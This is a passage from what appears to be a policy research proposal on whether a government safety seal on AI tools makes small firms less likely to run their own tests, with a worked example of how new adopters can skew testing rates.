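The seal has to be true, so the tools should run on models that a government has tested. Ideally, the government would have tested only for severe misuse, while the half-hour test would cover everyday mistakes. The seal would then give firms almost no good reason to skip the test, so a fall in testing would be evidence that they were falsely reassured rather than responding sensibly to the government's testing. The scoped label should omit the line that makes it valid only after a local test, because otherwise the trial couldn't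 separate the effect of stating the scope from the effect of requiring a test. A fourth group of 385 firms could see a label with that line.

If a trial recruits only firms that have already decided to buy a tool, a seal can't change the results by attracting new buyers. Suppose that without a seal, 40 of 100 firms adopt a tool and 20 of them test it. With a seal, the same 40 firms adopt and 20 still test, but another 20 firms also adopt and only 4 of them test. Testing among adopters falls from 50% to 40% even though no firm has become less careful. But the number of firms using the tool untested rises from 20 to 36, so a separate trial with undecided firms would also be worth running.

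Researchers should also record what each firm lets its tool do, and return after six months to see whether anyone still reads the output. Firms that know they are being studied may be more careful than usual, and a free test is easier to accept than one they have to design themselves, so the trial would probably overstate how much small firms test. Comparing the groups could still show whether a plain seal makes them test less.
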